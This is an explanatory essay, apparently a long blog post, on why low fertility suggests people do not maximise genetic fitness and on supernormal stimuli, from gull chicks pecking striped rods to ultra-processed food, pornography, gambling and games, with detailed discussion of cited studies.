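Kaplan and three colleagues published a test in 1995 using men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. They had planned to interview a representative sample of 750 Anglo and Hispanic men over fifty about their children and what they had invested in them, according to a grant summary on Grantome. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012), Goodman, Koupil and Lawson describe the eventual sample as an opportunistic one of men at service stations. They count the study among several in which children from small families gained an advantage in education or wealth but didn't go on to have more children of their own. If each child has as many children regardless of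 family size, a man with more children will have more grandchildren. But the Albuquerque study followed the families for only one generation, so it couldn't test whether having fewer children leads to more descendants over several generations.

Goodman and colleagues could test it, because Swedish registers allowed them to follow families for much longer. They began with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and traced their descendants to the end of 2009. Many of those descendants could still have children, so a simple count would have favoured families that reproduced early. The researchers instead estimated each person's fitness as

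F = ½V₁ + ¼V₂ + ⅛V₃ + ¹⁄₁₆V₄

Here V₁ is the combined reproductive value of the person's sons and daughters, V₂ is that of the grandchildren, and so on. Each fraction is the average share of the person's genes that a descendant in that generation carries.

Small families did improve children's education and income. People whose parents had seven or more children had school marks a third of a standard deviation lower than people whose parents had one or two. They were also less likely to go to university and had lower incomes. The benefit of a small family was largest in homes that were already well off. The effect lasted for generations but became weaker. The size of the family that cohort members grew up in explained 2.0% of the variation in their own education, 1.1% in their children's and 0.3% in their grandchildren's.

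These advantages didn't produce more descendants. Estimated fitness rose in almost a straight line with the number of children a person had, even for the largest families, and this was true of people from both richer and poorer homes. Since childless people leave no descendants, someone with six children had roughly three times the estimated fitness of someone with two. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average. Goodman and colleagues conclude that the best number for fitness was far higher, though they can't say what it was because they found no peak.

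The cohort also illustrates Vining's problem. People from higher-status homes had more children than others, mainly because fewer of the men remained childless. But most of the cohort would have started families in the 1940s and 1950s, the period that Vining considered exceptional. The effect of status had disappeared in the next generation.

Goodman and colleagues didn't assign family sizes at random, so they can't rule out that each couple had the number of children that was best for their own fitness. If healthy couples with helpful relatives could raise six children and other couples only two, fitness would still rise with family size, even though everybody was maximising. But an extra child would then have to sharply reduce how many children each sibling went on to have. The cohort's children had 1.8 children each on average, so a couple with two children could expect 3.6 grandchildren.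 A third child would reduce that total only if the three siblings then averaged fewer than 1.2 children each. It is hard to believe that a third child had such a large effect in most families in a rich welfare state.

The objection also fails where other people bear the cost of raising the child. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he wants children but has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks to make his genes as common as possible in the next generation. Clinics reject many donors, and many countries limit how often clinics may use one man's sperm, but a man who wanted only to spread his genes would still apply, and most men never do.

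### The number of children people want

People also tend to have fewer children than they say they want, but this shortfall is much smaller. In a 2026 survey by the United Nations Population Fund, Indian women aged 18 to 39 gave 2.1 as the ideal number of children, while India's fertility rate was 1.9. About 85% of childless respondents aged 35 to 39 wanted to become parents, according to Pravda.Ru's *India's population to hit 1.7 billion before peaking in 40 years*.

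The gap of 0.2 is a rough guide to how many people miss their goals. A fertility rate measures births in one year, and it drops when women postpone having children, even if they eventually have just as many. In South Korea, the birth rate of women aged 25 to 29 fell by almost a third between 2020 and 2025, while that of women aged 35 to 39 rose by almost a quarter. Differences in opposite directions also cancel out in an average. If half of all women had one child more than they wanted and the other half had one fewer, the average gap would be zero.

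If every woman in India had the number of children she considers ideal, the average would be 2.1. But if Indian families resemble the Swedish ones, most women would still have far fewer children than would maximise their fitness. A couple who want two children and have two, but could have raised five, have met their goal with much lower fitness than they could have had.

Such a couple may also rank outcomes consistently, with two children at the top. Low fertility is therefore strong evidence that people don't maximise fitness, but it doesn't show that they lack a utility function. Some of the childless people in their late thirties who want children have no partner, are infertile or can't afford a child, while others may have kept putting it off for the sake of other things. A survey of what people want can't distinguish these cases.

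### What selection may do next

Reliable contraception changes which traits natural selection favours. A strong sex drive no longer leads to many births, but a strong wish for children still does. If part of the variation in this wish is genetic, the genes that strengthen it should become more common.

*Evolution Fertility and the Ageing Population* models how fertility recovers after a change in the environment reduces it. In the model, some people remain genetically inclined to have more children than others, so selection pushes fertility up again. The paper proposes that a recent rise in fertility in rich countries was the start of a recovery to above-replacement levels.

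How quickly this could happen depends on how much of the variation is genetic. A standard formula for the change in a trait over one generation is

R = h²S

where h² is the share of the variation that comes from genes whose effects add up, and S is the difference between the average parent, counted once for each child, and the average person. For number of children, S equals the variance divided by the mean, which is about 1 if births are spread roughly at random. If h² were 0.1, fertility would rise by 0.1 children per generation. The European Union's rate was 1.34 in 2024, so it would take nearly eight generations, or well over two centuries, to reach 2.1. If h² were 0.3, it would take about 75 years.

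The Swedish study suggests that the effect may be weak. People whose parents had seven or more children had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from the smallest families, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the people from these large families died young, which hid some of the effect. Most of the cohort also had their children before the contraceptive pill, when the wish for children may have mattered less than it does now.

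The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate that the average country has been losing about 0.06 births per woman each year, which is nearly two per generation. Fertility can't fall at that speed for long, but even a much slower decline would outweigh selection. So far the predicted recovery has not come. The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* reports that the EU's 2024 rate is the lowest since its records began in 2001. Japan Herald's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025* reports that Japan's rate fell for the tenth year in a row in 2025, to 1.14. South Korea's rose by 0.05, but selection acts far too slowly to explain a gain within a single year.

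These figures are evidence against the paper's timing but not its mechanism, since selection could still raise fertility over centuries. Populations could become much smaller in the meantime. Geruso and Spears (2023) stress that fertility rates now normal in much of the world would cause the population to decline. At the EU's current rate, and without migration, each generation would be about 64% as large as the one before, so the fifth would be about a tenth of the original size.

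### Eight billion people

People who compare human evolution with AI training often argue about whether humans are a success or a failure by the standard of fitness. The population of more than eight billion suggests that human drives served reproduction very well, but contraception and the choice of small families suggest that those drives no longer reliably lead to it. Alexander makes the comparison because training might also produce a system whose objective is closely correlated with the intended one but not identical to it. The human case shows that an optimisation process can have this result, but not how likely it is in a different kind of process.

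The size of the population is a poor measure of whether people maximise fitness. Selection favours genes that spread faster than their rivals, and a gene does not become more common relative to its rivals if the whole species grows at the same rate. The population also grew largely because deaths began to fall before births did. People wanted to stay alive and keep their children fed and healthy, and they became much better at it. While hunger and disease were killing many children, those wishes led to more descendants.

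Human drives still serve reproduction to some extent. Most people have children, and many who have none would like some. Alexander suspects that his own liking for children is another proxy for reproduction, perhaps a more robust one than the sex drive. But as child mortality fell and wealth rose, most people chose smaller families.

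## How does a supernormal stimulus lower the payoff of an impulse?

When a newly hatched herring gull pecks at its parent's bill, the parent brings up food. The bill is yellow with a red patch on the lower half, and chicks aim mostly at the patch. Niko Tinbergen, a pioneer in the study of animal behaviour, and his co-author Perdeck tested which features made chicks peck by showing them a series of slightly altered model heads (recounted in Ross-Smith, 2009, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, a Cardiff University doctoral thesis). The object that worked best, described in their 1950 paper, was a long, thin red rod that hardly looked like a gull and had three white rings near its pointed tip.

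The rod is a *supernormal stimulus*, which *Supernormal Stimuli* (Barrett, 2016) defines as one that draws an instinctive reaction more strongly than the stimulus for which the instinct evolved. But a chick that pecks at the rod gets no food. The strength of an animal's response doesn't determine how much the response benefits it, although the two were usually correlated in the environment where the response evolved.

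### Responding to a few features

A rod can replace a parent only if the chick responds to a few features of the bill and ignores the rest of the bird. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, reviewed experiments suggesting that innate responses generally work this way. In spring, male three-spined sticklebacks have red bellies and defend territories against other males. They attacked crude models with red undersides much more intensely than realistic models without red. A model held head down, like a threatening male, provoked a fight, but the same model held head up, like a female ready to spawn, led the male to show it his nest. Robins attacked a bundle of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

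A red belly or breast normally indicates a rival, but not when an experimenter presents the red without the rival. A robin that attacks a tuft of red feathers gets no payoff from the attack, because there is no rival to drive away.

Incubating birds are just as easy to mislead. Tinbergen noted that gulls will sit on many rounded objects of widely varying size and colour. In 1938 he and Konrad Lorenz described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg. Dewey writes in an online psychology textbook that the movement, once triggered, runs to completion, and that Lorenz found a gigantic egg would also trigger it. Ross-Smith lists studies that found greylag geese, herring gulls, oystercatchers and pied flycatchers respond supernormally to eggs of particular sizes or colours.

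A goose that wanted goslings would have no use for an egg no goose could have laid. But a preference for large eggs may well have helped birds that met only natural eggs. Ross-Smith cites evidence that gull chicks from larger eggs hatch bigger and in better condition, so a parent that favoured the larger of two natural eggs would often have favoured the chick with better prospects.

### The red patch and the adjusted data

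Tinbergen's data on gull chicks are less clear evidence of a preference for red patches over other colours than many accounts suggest. Goethe had earlier shown chicks two stuffed heads, one with its natural red patch and one with the patch painted yellow to match the bill. One pair of chicks pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head. The yellow paint removed the contrast as well as the colour, so this result couldn't show that the patch had to be red. Tinbergen pointed out that someone should test other colours.

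In Tinbergen's own test, published in Dutch in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) explains that he blamed this surprising result on a mistake in his method, since he had shown the red-patched model more often than any of the others, and that he adjusted his figures to allow for this. He later described the experiment as if the chicks had seen every model equally often, but he never ran that version.

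ten Cate and colleagues carried out both versions, using replicas of the original models. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the rest, it again failed to come first. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first and the order of the others stayed the same. The chicks had lost interest in the red-patched model because they had seen it so much.

The replication supports Tinbergen's guess about what had gone wrong. His adjustment was poor evidence by itself because he made it after an unwelcome result. The replication concerns the natural red patch, so it leaves open whether chicks prefer the rod to a head. It also shows that an innate response can weaken within a short series of trials.

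### What makes the rod attractive

Tinbergen and Perdeck had not tested the rod's advantage statistically. Ross-Smith did so with lesser black-backed gulls, close relatives of herring gulls. In 30 seconds, 31 chicks that had hatched in an incubator and never seen a parent gave an average of 21.7 pecks to the rod and 17.1 to a flat card model of a gull's head in profile. The difference was statistically significant, but the chicks pecked the rod only about 27% more.

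She then added the rod's features to the model head one at a time and tested another 22 chicks.

| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Red rod with three white stripes | 20.9 |

The white stripes made the largest difference, even though no gull in this group has them. The four separate gains over the ordinary head add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's lead of 10.5. The chicks therefore responded roughly as if each feature added its own share of pecks. A response that works this way doesn't depend on whether the whole object resembles a gull.

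But the size of the effect varied a great deal. In a further trial, another 22 chicks saw the ordinary head, the rod, and heads that each had three of the rod's four features. They pecked the ordinary head 20.1 times and the rod 22.0 times, which was not a significant difference. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing so many attractive models had made the chicks peck more in general. The chicks may also have been responding about as strongly as they could. Either way, the rod's advantage depends partly on what else a chick has just seen.

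Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod attracted chicks because a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, and the red patch looks long and thin from that angle. Ross-Smith tested this by including a model of the head seen from below in her first experiment, but it drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the profile did. The idea also doesn't explain why chicks of gull species without a red patch respond in the same way.

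She prefers the explanation that the rod resembles food, in which case the chick is trying to eat it rather than begging from an exaggerated parent. Young chicks on Flat Holm eat reddish, segmented ragworms, and in her feeding experiments chicks tended to choose items that were striped, red or thin. She also cites a 1981 study in which chicks called when they saw model heads but stayed almost silent while pecking vigorously at rods. Her results couldn't rule out a third explanation, that the preference is an accident of the chick's nervous system and never had any use. Under all three explanations, the chick can peck hardest at an object that gives it nothing.

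### Why a response can peak outside the natural range

Suppose the eggs of some bird are between 80 and 90 mm long, and the longer ones hatch into healthier chicks. One parent favours the longer of any two eggs. Another does the same up to 90 mm but rejects anything longer. As long as they meet only natural eggs, the two parents behave identically and raise the same number of chicks, so selection can't favour the second.

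Selection would have shaped the bird's response only to eggs in the natural range, 80 to 90 mm long, where longer eggs would draw a stronger response. Beyond 90 mm, the response would depend on how the bird's nervous system happened to work, and if it was still increasing at 90 mm, it could easily go on increasing for a while. Ross-Smith describes such preferences as hidden until the animal meets a stimulus that reveals them.

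A response does not always keep growing as the stimulus is exaggerated. When Ross-Smith varied the thickness of the rod, chicks gave 13.3 pecks to a rod 1 mm thick, 18.6 to rods of 3 and 4.5 mm, and 15.7 to one of 12 mm. A preference can also be partial. Female sticklebacks followed a dummy male 25% longer than the largest real male in their population more than they followed a smaller dummy, but they divided their attention roughly in proportion to the dummies' sizes.

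Even a familiar natural stimulus may not draw the strongest response. An Arctic tern's beak is plain red in the breeding season and has a black tip in winter. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* (1964) reports that chicks pecked less at a plain red model than at one with a black tip, although the plain one matches the beaks of the parents that feed them. A response can evidently be useful even if the object that makes it useful doesn't trigger it most strongly.

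A preference may also have evolved for a purpose other than choosing a mate. Females of several fish species prefer red males, including in species whose males are not red. Red food often contains carotenoids, pigments that animals need but can't make, so a preference for red that helped females find food could have made red males attractive before any males were red.

Learning can also shift a response beyond the familiar range. An animal that learns to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one often responds most to a new stimulus that lies past the rewarded one, away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this *peak shift*. An invented example shows how it could happen. A bird finds food under 10 cm discs but not under 8 cm discs. It becomes attracted to discs near 10 cm and wary of discs near 8 cm, and each reaction spreads to similar sizes. The numbers below assume that wariness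 is half as strong as attraction and spreads in the same way.

| Width of disc | Attraction | Wariness | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 cm | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 cm | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 11 cm | 9 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 12 cm | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The bird responds most to an 11 cm disc, which it has never seen. It associates this disc with food slightly less than the 10 cm one, but the larger disc reminds it much less of the disc with no food. Some researchers think peak shift and innate supernormal responses are essentially the same phenomenon, while others place them on a continuum from fixed to learned. Peak shift can't easily explain why the gull chicks liked the rod, because they hatched in an incubator and had never been fed by a parent.

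### Counting the cost

The payoff of an impulse over some period depends on how often the animal meets each kind of object, how often it responds and how much good each response does:

payoff = meetings × chance of responding × value of each response

Suppose that an animal meets fruit ten times and eats it on 40% of those occasions, and that each fruit it eats is worth +5 points of fitness. Its payoff is 10 × 0.4 × 5 = 20. Now sweets take the place of five of the fruits. The animal eats sweets 90% of the time, and each one does harm worth −2:

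(5 × 0.4 × 5) + (5 × 0.9 × −2) = 10 − 9 = 1

The animal's appetite still follows the same rule, but its payoff has fallen by 95%. If the animal had found sweets no more tempting than fruit and eaten them only 40% of the time, its payoff would have been 10 − 4 = 6.

Missing five chances to eat fruit accounts for 10 of the 19 points lost. Eating harmful sweets as often as it would have eaten fruit accounts for another 4. The extra appetite for sweets accounts for the remaining 5, about a quarter of the total, so most of the loss would have occurred even without the stronger response.

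A sweet that does some good could still lower the payoff if it displaces something better. Each encounter with fruit is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 points on average. If a sweet were worth +2, each encounter with one would be worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and replacing five of the ten fruits with sweets would reduce the total from 20 to 19. Adding five sweets to the ten fruits would instead raise the total to 29.

The appetite in the original example is also still slightly better than none, because without it the animal would eat nothing and score 0 instead of 1. If sweets replaced six of the ten fruits, the total would be 8 − 10.8 = −2.8, and the animal would do better with no appetite for either food.

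An agent that aimed at fitness and knew the effects of sweets would score at least 10. But as with the robot that shot at holograms, the loss alone doesn't show that the impulse is a tendency, because a utility maximiser that mistook sweets for unusually good fruit could also lose all 19 points.

### When a new cue becomes a trap

Biologists call it an *evolutionary trap* when a changed environment makes a once useful cue lead an animal to a choice that lowers its fitness. A trap requires an old response, a new object that triggers it, and a better option that the animal passes up. The new object doesn't have to be a supernormal stimulus, since an animal that eats sweets exactly as readily as fruit still falls from 20 points to 6.

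Mayflies, for example, find water by the polarised light it reflects, and they also lay eggs on asphalt and other surfaces that polarise light similarly. Their young live in water, so these eggs are lost whether the mayflies prefer asphalt to a stream or can't tell them apart.

The loss of fitness is less obvious when male jewel beetles in Australia try to mate with beer bottles. A male loses fitness if the bottle keeps him from a female he would otherwise have found, or if he dies in the attempt. If he gives up quickly, or no female is nearby, he may lose almost nothing. A beetle on a bottle is responding to the wrong object, but measuring the loss would require comparing the matings or survival of males with and without bottles around. The same applies to the artificial pheromones that Ross-Smith includes among supernormal stimuli, which attract male moths more strongly than a real female's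 scent.

The common cuckoo lays its egg in another species' nest, and the cuckoo chick usually throws out the host's own eggs or young. The foster parents then feed it for weeks. Ross-Smith gives cuckoo chicks as a natural example of supernormality, because their large, colourful mouths and intense begging stimulate the hosts more than their own young would, though she notes that some evidence points the other way. Once the hosts' own brood is dead, feeding the cuckoo can't produce any descendants for them, whether or not its begging is supernormal. Supernormal begging would add to the loss if it made them work harder or delayed another attempt to breed.

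Responding to a supernormal stimulus does no harm when the exaggerated cue is still associated with something useful. Male bowerbirds build structures called bowers for courtship and often decorate them with objects the same colour as common foods. A preference that evolved for foraging may draw a female to these objects, but if only healthy males can build the best bowers, her choice may still get her a good mate.

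A gull with white stripes on its bill would presumably make its chicks peck harder, and it would still feed them. But Ross-Smith gives reasons why the stripes might be a disadvantage. Fast pecking uses energy, and a chick has to stop pecking at the bill and turn to the food when it arrives. Beyond some point, a stronger response could reduce the payoff even when the parent is real.

### Escape by learning and by selection

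Gull chicks start with broad innate preferences and quickly narrow them. Among wild-reared chicks, the lightest, presumably the youngest, responded well to flat card models. Heavier chicks pecked less at those and more at three-dimensional models and real heads. Ross-Smith thinks the older chicks had probably learned what their parents looked like. Chicks can learn this easily in a natural nest because a parent's bill soon produces food and other objects don't.

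Learning can help only if the animal gets useful feedback in time to act on it. A mayfly dies soon after laying its eggs and never finds out what became of them. With sweets, the taste rewards the eater at once, while the harm may take years to appear and has many other possible causes.

Selection can act on results that no individual notices, but it needs inherited differences between individuals, and the useful kind of difference may be rare. Suppose that some animals in the example inherit an appetite half as strong for everything. They eat fruit 20% of the time and sweets 45% of the time, so with five of each they score

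(5 × 0.2 × 5) + (5 × 0.45 × −2) = 5 − 4.5 = 0.5

This is worse than the 1 point they would get with the full appetite. Selection will not favour weakening the appetite for sweets and fruit alike as long as it does more good than harm overall. With six sweets and four fruits, the weaker appetite would reduce the loss from 2.8 points to 1.4, and selection would favour it even though it also meant eating less fruit.

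The better change is to respond less to sweets alone. Cutting that response from 90% to 40% would raise the payoff from 1 to 6, and eliminating it would raise the payoff to 10. But the animal must be able to tell sweets from fruit. Birds that raise cuckoos' young have the same problem with eggs and chicks, and it can get harder over time, because cuckoos whose eggs the hosts fail to recognise leave more young. But roads and beer bottles don't evolve to become more deceptive, so mayflies and beetles could in principle escape if some inherited the ability to tell the difference and enough survived in the meantime.

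## Which human behaviours are responses to supernormal stimuli?

Animals mostly meet supernormal stimuli when experimenters build them, but people can make their own, as the psychologist Deirdre Barrett points out. Her examples run from sugary drinks and pornography to television, video games and stuffed animals with huge eyes. For a human behaviour to be a harmful response to a supernormal stimulus, it has to meet four conditions:

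- People have an evolved response to some natural stimulus.
- The new stimulus lies outside the range that shaped the response.
- People respond to it more strongly than to the natural stimulus.
- Responding has a cost that someone can measure.

The claim that modern temptations are harmful needs its own evidence, because Barrett's definition of a supernormal stimulus doesn't include harm. That evidence is best for food, because researchers can house volunteers on a ward and weigh their leftovers.

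### Trials of ultra-processed food

Ultra-processed foods, such as sweets, many breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread, are industrial products that combine food extracts with additives. For *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (2019), Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues kept ten men and ten women on a hospital ward for four weeks. Each spent two weeks on a diet that was about 80% ultra-processed by energy and two weeks on a diet with no ultra-processed food, in random order. The researchers offered about twice as much food as each person needed and told everyone to eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals on the two diets offered similar amounts of energy, sugar, fat, salt and fibre. People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, whereas they lost 0.9 kg on the other diet.

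A smaller Japanese trial by Hamano and colleagues found a gap of 813 calories, as Nestle (2024) reports on her food policy blog. Its nine participants, all overweight men, spent one week on each diet.

Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, ran a longer trial in England. They delivered a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet, each for eight weeks, to the homes of 55 overweight adults. Both diets followed the national advice on healthy eating. People lost about 2.1% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.1% on the ultra-processed one. Changes in body composition implied a gap of 170 calories a day between the diets, while the participants' own reports implied 327. The participants already got two thirds of their energy from ultra-processed food, so the ultra-processed diet was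 mostly a healthier version of their usual one.

Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026) argue in *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* that such trials don't establish processing as a cause of obesity. Intake on Hall's ultra-processed diet fell by 25.5 calories each day, and they calculate that the gap between the diets would have closed within another two weeks. But intake on the other diet also fell, by 7.7 calories each day, so the gap shrank by about 18 calories a day and would have taken about three more weeks to close at that rate. Two weeks of data are also a poor guide to the next three. In the second week of each diet, the gap was still 459 calories.

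Rutigliani and colleagues also note that obesity in the United States rose from about 12% to almost 35% of the population between 1980 and 2016, while the share of highly processed food in the diet barely changed. Processing alone is therefore a hard way to explain the rise, but less so if people were eating more of everything, because they would then have eaten more processed food even though its share stayed the same.

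Nobody paid for meals on the ward, so price can't explain the result there, but it could explain much of why people buy ultra-processed food elsewhere. Hall and colleagues estimated that the ingredients for a week of ultra-processed meals cost $106, compared with $151 for the unprocessed ones. Ultra-processed food also keeps well and needs little cooking, so people would have reasons to buy it even if they found it no more tempting than unprocessed food.

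### Why people ate more

If exaggerated taste caused the overeating, people should have enjoyed the ultra-processed meals more. Hall's volunteers ate about a fifth more on the ultra-processed diet but rated the two diets about equally pleasant. The average difference was 5 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be chance, although a trial of 20 people can't rule out a difference of around 11 points. The volunteers' ratings of hunger and fullness were also similar. However, Dicken and colleagues found that people rated the minimally processed diet lower for flavour, so taste may matter in some trials.

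One likely cause is energy density, the number of calories in each gram of food. The researchers had added fibre to the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals, and the drinks made those meals look less dense than they were. Without drinks, the ultra-processed food offered had about 85% more calories per gram than the unprocessed food. Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reanalysed the trial and found that the average unprocessed meal weighed 666 grams and supplied 719 calories. At 1.96 calories per gram, people would have needed 367 grams of the ultra-processed food to get the same calories. They ate 424 grams, which was much less food than in the unprocessed meals but still 57 grams too much to offset the extra density fully.

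An appetite that adjusts imperfectly to dense food is different from an unusually strong attraction to it. The density was also within the natural range. Foragers eat honey, which has about three calories per gram, and nuts, which have about six, though probably not at every meal.

People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by 17 calories a minute. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, tested the effect of eating speed by giving 41 adults two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each. One consisted of foods whose texture slows eating and the other of foods that people eat quickly. The researchers matched the diets for energy density and how much people liked them. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, and the difference didn't fade over the two weeks. The slow diet also contained more protein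 and less fat, so texture may not explain the whole difference, although the researchers found no sign that these nutrients contributed to it.

Protein could also account for part of Hall's result. His volunteers ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets, and the ultra-processed food contained slightly less of it per calorie. If people tend to eat until they have had enough protein, they would eat more of that food. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most half of the gap. In *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, 21 young adults ate 196 fewer calories a day when their ultra-processed food was 30% protein instead of 13%, but they still ate more than they burned. Overeating to get enough protein would be the result of an evolved appetite, but not a response to an exaggerated stimulus.

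A second trial on the same American ward was designed to separate the causes. Hall (2024) presented results in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* from the first 18 of a planned 36 people, who spent a week on each of four diets. Hall explained in an interview with CSPI, an American consumer group, that "hyper-palatable" foods are those high in certain pairs of ingredients, such as fat with sugar or fat with salt.

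| Diet | Energy from ultra-processed food | Energy from hyper-palatable food | Calories per gram, without drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 |
| Ultra-processed, low density | 81% | 55% | 1.01 |
| Ultra-processed, high density | 80% | 56% | 1.90 |
| Ultra-processed, high density, more hyper-palatable | 88% | 74% | 1.95 |

Hall gives gaps in intake of about 1,000, 200, 630 and 170 calories a day. The last three add up to the first, so the 1,000 is most likely the gap between the bottom and top diets in the table, and the others are the gaps between successive diets. On that reading, cutting hyper-palatable food reduced intake by 200 calories a day, lowering the density by 630, and removing the processing by 170. Only the effect of density was statistically clear. However, the comparison tested exaggerated taste a little less strongly than density, because the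 share of hyper-palatable food fell by a quarter while the density fell by almost half. Ratings of pleasantness again didn't differ significantly, and neither did eating speed, so a large gap in intake can arise without faster eating. These were interim results, and Hall was still analysing the data in October 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

The extra eating seems to depend on the food available at the time. In *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025), 27 people aged 18 to 25 spent two weeks on each of two diets with fixed calories, one mostly ultra-processed and one not, and then chose freely from a buffet. Overall, they ate no more after the ultra-processed diet than after the other. Those aged 18 to 21 did eat more, but this result came from an exploratory analysis of part of a small sample.

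### Fat and carbohydrate together

The best candidate for a truly supernormal feature of food is the combination of fat and carbohydrate. Brunstrom and colleagues measure it with a blend index:

blend = 1 − |2x − 1|

Here x is carbohydrate's share of the energy that comes from carbohydrate and fat. A food with equal energy from each scores 1, one with a 75:25 split scores 0.5, and pure sugar or pure oil scores 0. In the cited experiments, people found evenly blended foods, such as croissants, more rewarding than foods with the same calories mainly from fat, like cheese, or mainly from carbohydrate, like pretzels. Other researchers replicated the finding in the United States and Britain. This resembles the gull chicks' response to the striped rod, because people responded more strongly to the blended foods even though the calories were equal.

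In Hall's first trial, ultra-processed lunches scored 0.82 on average for how evenly they blended fat and carbohydrate, and unprocessed lunches scored 0.74. The separate foods in the unprocessed lunches scored only 0.43. People tended to eat more calories in meals with a more even blend. Brunstrom and colleagues had predicted that people would combine foods to get a better blend. If people do seek the blend from whatever foods are available, it is a preference and not only a tendency. But anyone who eats some of everything will mix fatty dishes with starchy ones, so the higher score for whole meals is weak evidence that people were seeking the blend.

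It is also doubtful that an even blend of fat and carbohydrate lies outside the natural range. Human milk gets roughly half its energy from fat and 40% from sugar, which gives it a score of about 0.89. A croissant exceeds milk far more in calories per gram than in the evenness of its blend.

### Pornography

People respond sexually to the sight of other people, and this response very likely evolved. Pornography triggers it with no partner present. For pornography to be supernormal, people would also have to respond to it more strongly than to a real partner. Barrett includes it among "larger-than-life temptations", but her summary of her book doesn't compare the two responses.

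How often people watch pornography doesn't show whether it is a supernormal stimulus, because frequency also depends on opportunity. Suppose a man has one chance a week to have sex with his partner and takes it 90% of the time. He also has 70 chances a week to watch pornography and takes 10% of them. He watches pornography seven times a week and has sex about once, although he is nine times as likely to take a given chance to have sex. Pornography may be popular mainly because it is free, private and always available.

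Learning could explain a strong habit too. Orgasm is rewarding, so a person who repeatedly reaches it while using a particular website will learn to go back there. The same can happen with erotic stories, even though text doesn't look like any natural stimulus. An experiment could test for an effect beyond learning by varying one feature, such as body proportions or the number of unfamiliar people shown, from ordinary values to ones never met in life.

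Pornography would reduce fitness to the extent that it replaces sex that would have led to children. If a couple uses contraception, having less sex doesn't reduce the number of births. Pornography could still damage a relationship that would otherwise have produced children. To measure this, researchers would have to separate its effects from those of loneliness or unhappiness with a partner, which may lead people to watch it.

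### Gambling

The evolved response behind gambling is hard to identify, but the cost is easy to measure. Someone who bets £1 every six seconds on a slot machine that returns 92% of stakes will lose £48 an hour on average.

Perhaps people evolved to keep trying for rewards that come only now and then, since a hunter who gave up after a few empty-handed days would have gone hungry. A slot machine might then exaggerate the pace, giving a gambler 600 results an hour where a hunter gets a few a day. But this is a guess about which natural stimulus the machine imitates, and others, such as the thrill of risk or the hope of sudden wealth, would fit as well.

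Ordinary learning explains much of the same behaviour. Rats and pigeons that receive food after an unpredictable number of presses on a lever or key press quickly and keep pressing long after the food stops. They do this for plain food pellets, so the reward need not be exaggerated. Slot machines pay out on a similar schedule. This capacity to learn evolved, but the flashing lights attract gamblers because they have accompanied winnings. To show that the pace of the game is supernormal, an experimenter would have to keep the average winnings the same, speed up the game beyond anything a forager could have experienced, and find that people became even more eager to play.

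### Games, television and war

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, writes that at least three people had died after playing online games for days without rest, and that others had lost spouses and jobs to World of Warcraft. He expects the market to supply the most engaging games that companies can sell. Supernormal stimuli could become common in this way without anyone intending to create them, because if people respond most to something beyond the natural range, companies that try many versions and keep the ones that sell will move towards it. However, companies also sell more by making things that people are glad to have bought, so commercial success is not a sign that a product is supernormal.

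Three deaths among millions of players show how far a few people will go, but little about how players usually respond. It's also unclear what games exaggerate. Online games offer company, status, difficult goals and unpredictable rewards, and a player might stay for any of them. Yudkowsky mentions the possibility that someone who plays for 57 hours has rationally decided that another hour of StarCraft matters more than anything else. This ranking may be unwise, but if the player's computer broke and he borrowed another to continue, he would be acting on a real preference.

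Barrett goes much further, calling supernormal stimuli driving forces behind obesity, addiction to television and games, and the violent wars of the past century. In her view, speeches about menacing enemies exploit instincts that evolved for defending territory. Such speeches may well work, but to count them as supernormal stimuli, she would have to show that they provoke people more than a real attacker does. Wars also have many other causes. A conscript who fights because deserters are shot, for example, isn't responding to an exaggerated enemy. Her list of supernormal stimuli even includes atomic bombs, though it is hard to see which natural stimulus they exaggerate.

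Stuffed animals with huge eyes do little harm, but they may be a better example than any of these, since researchers could easily vary the eye size and see which toy people prefer.

### Applying the label after the fact

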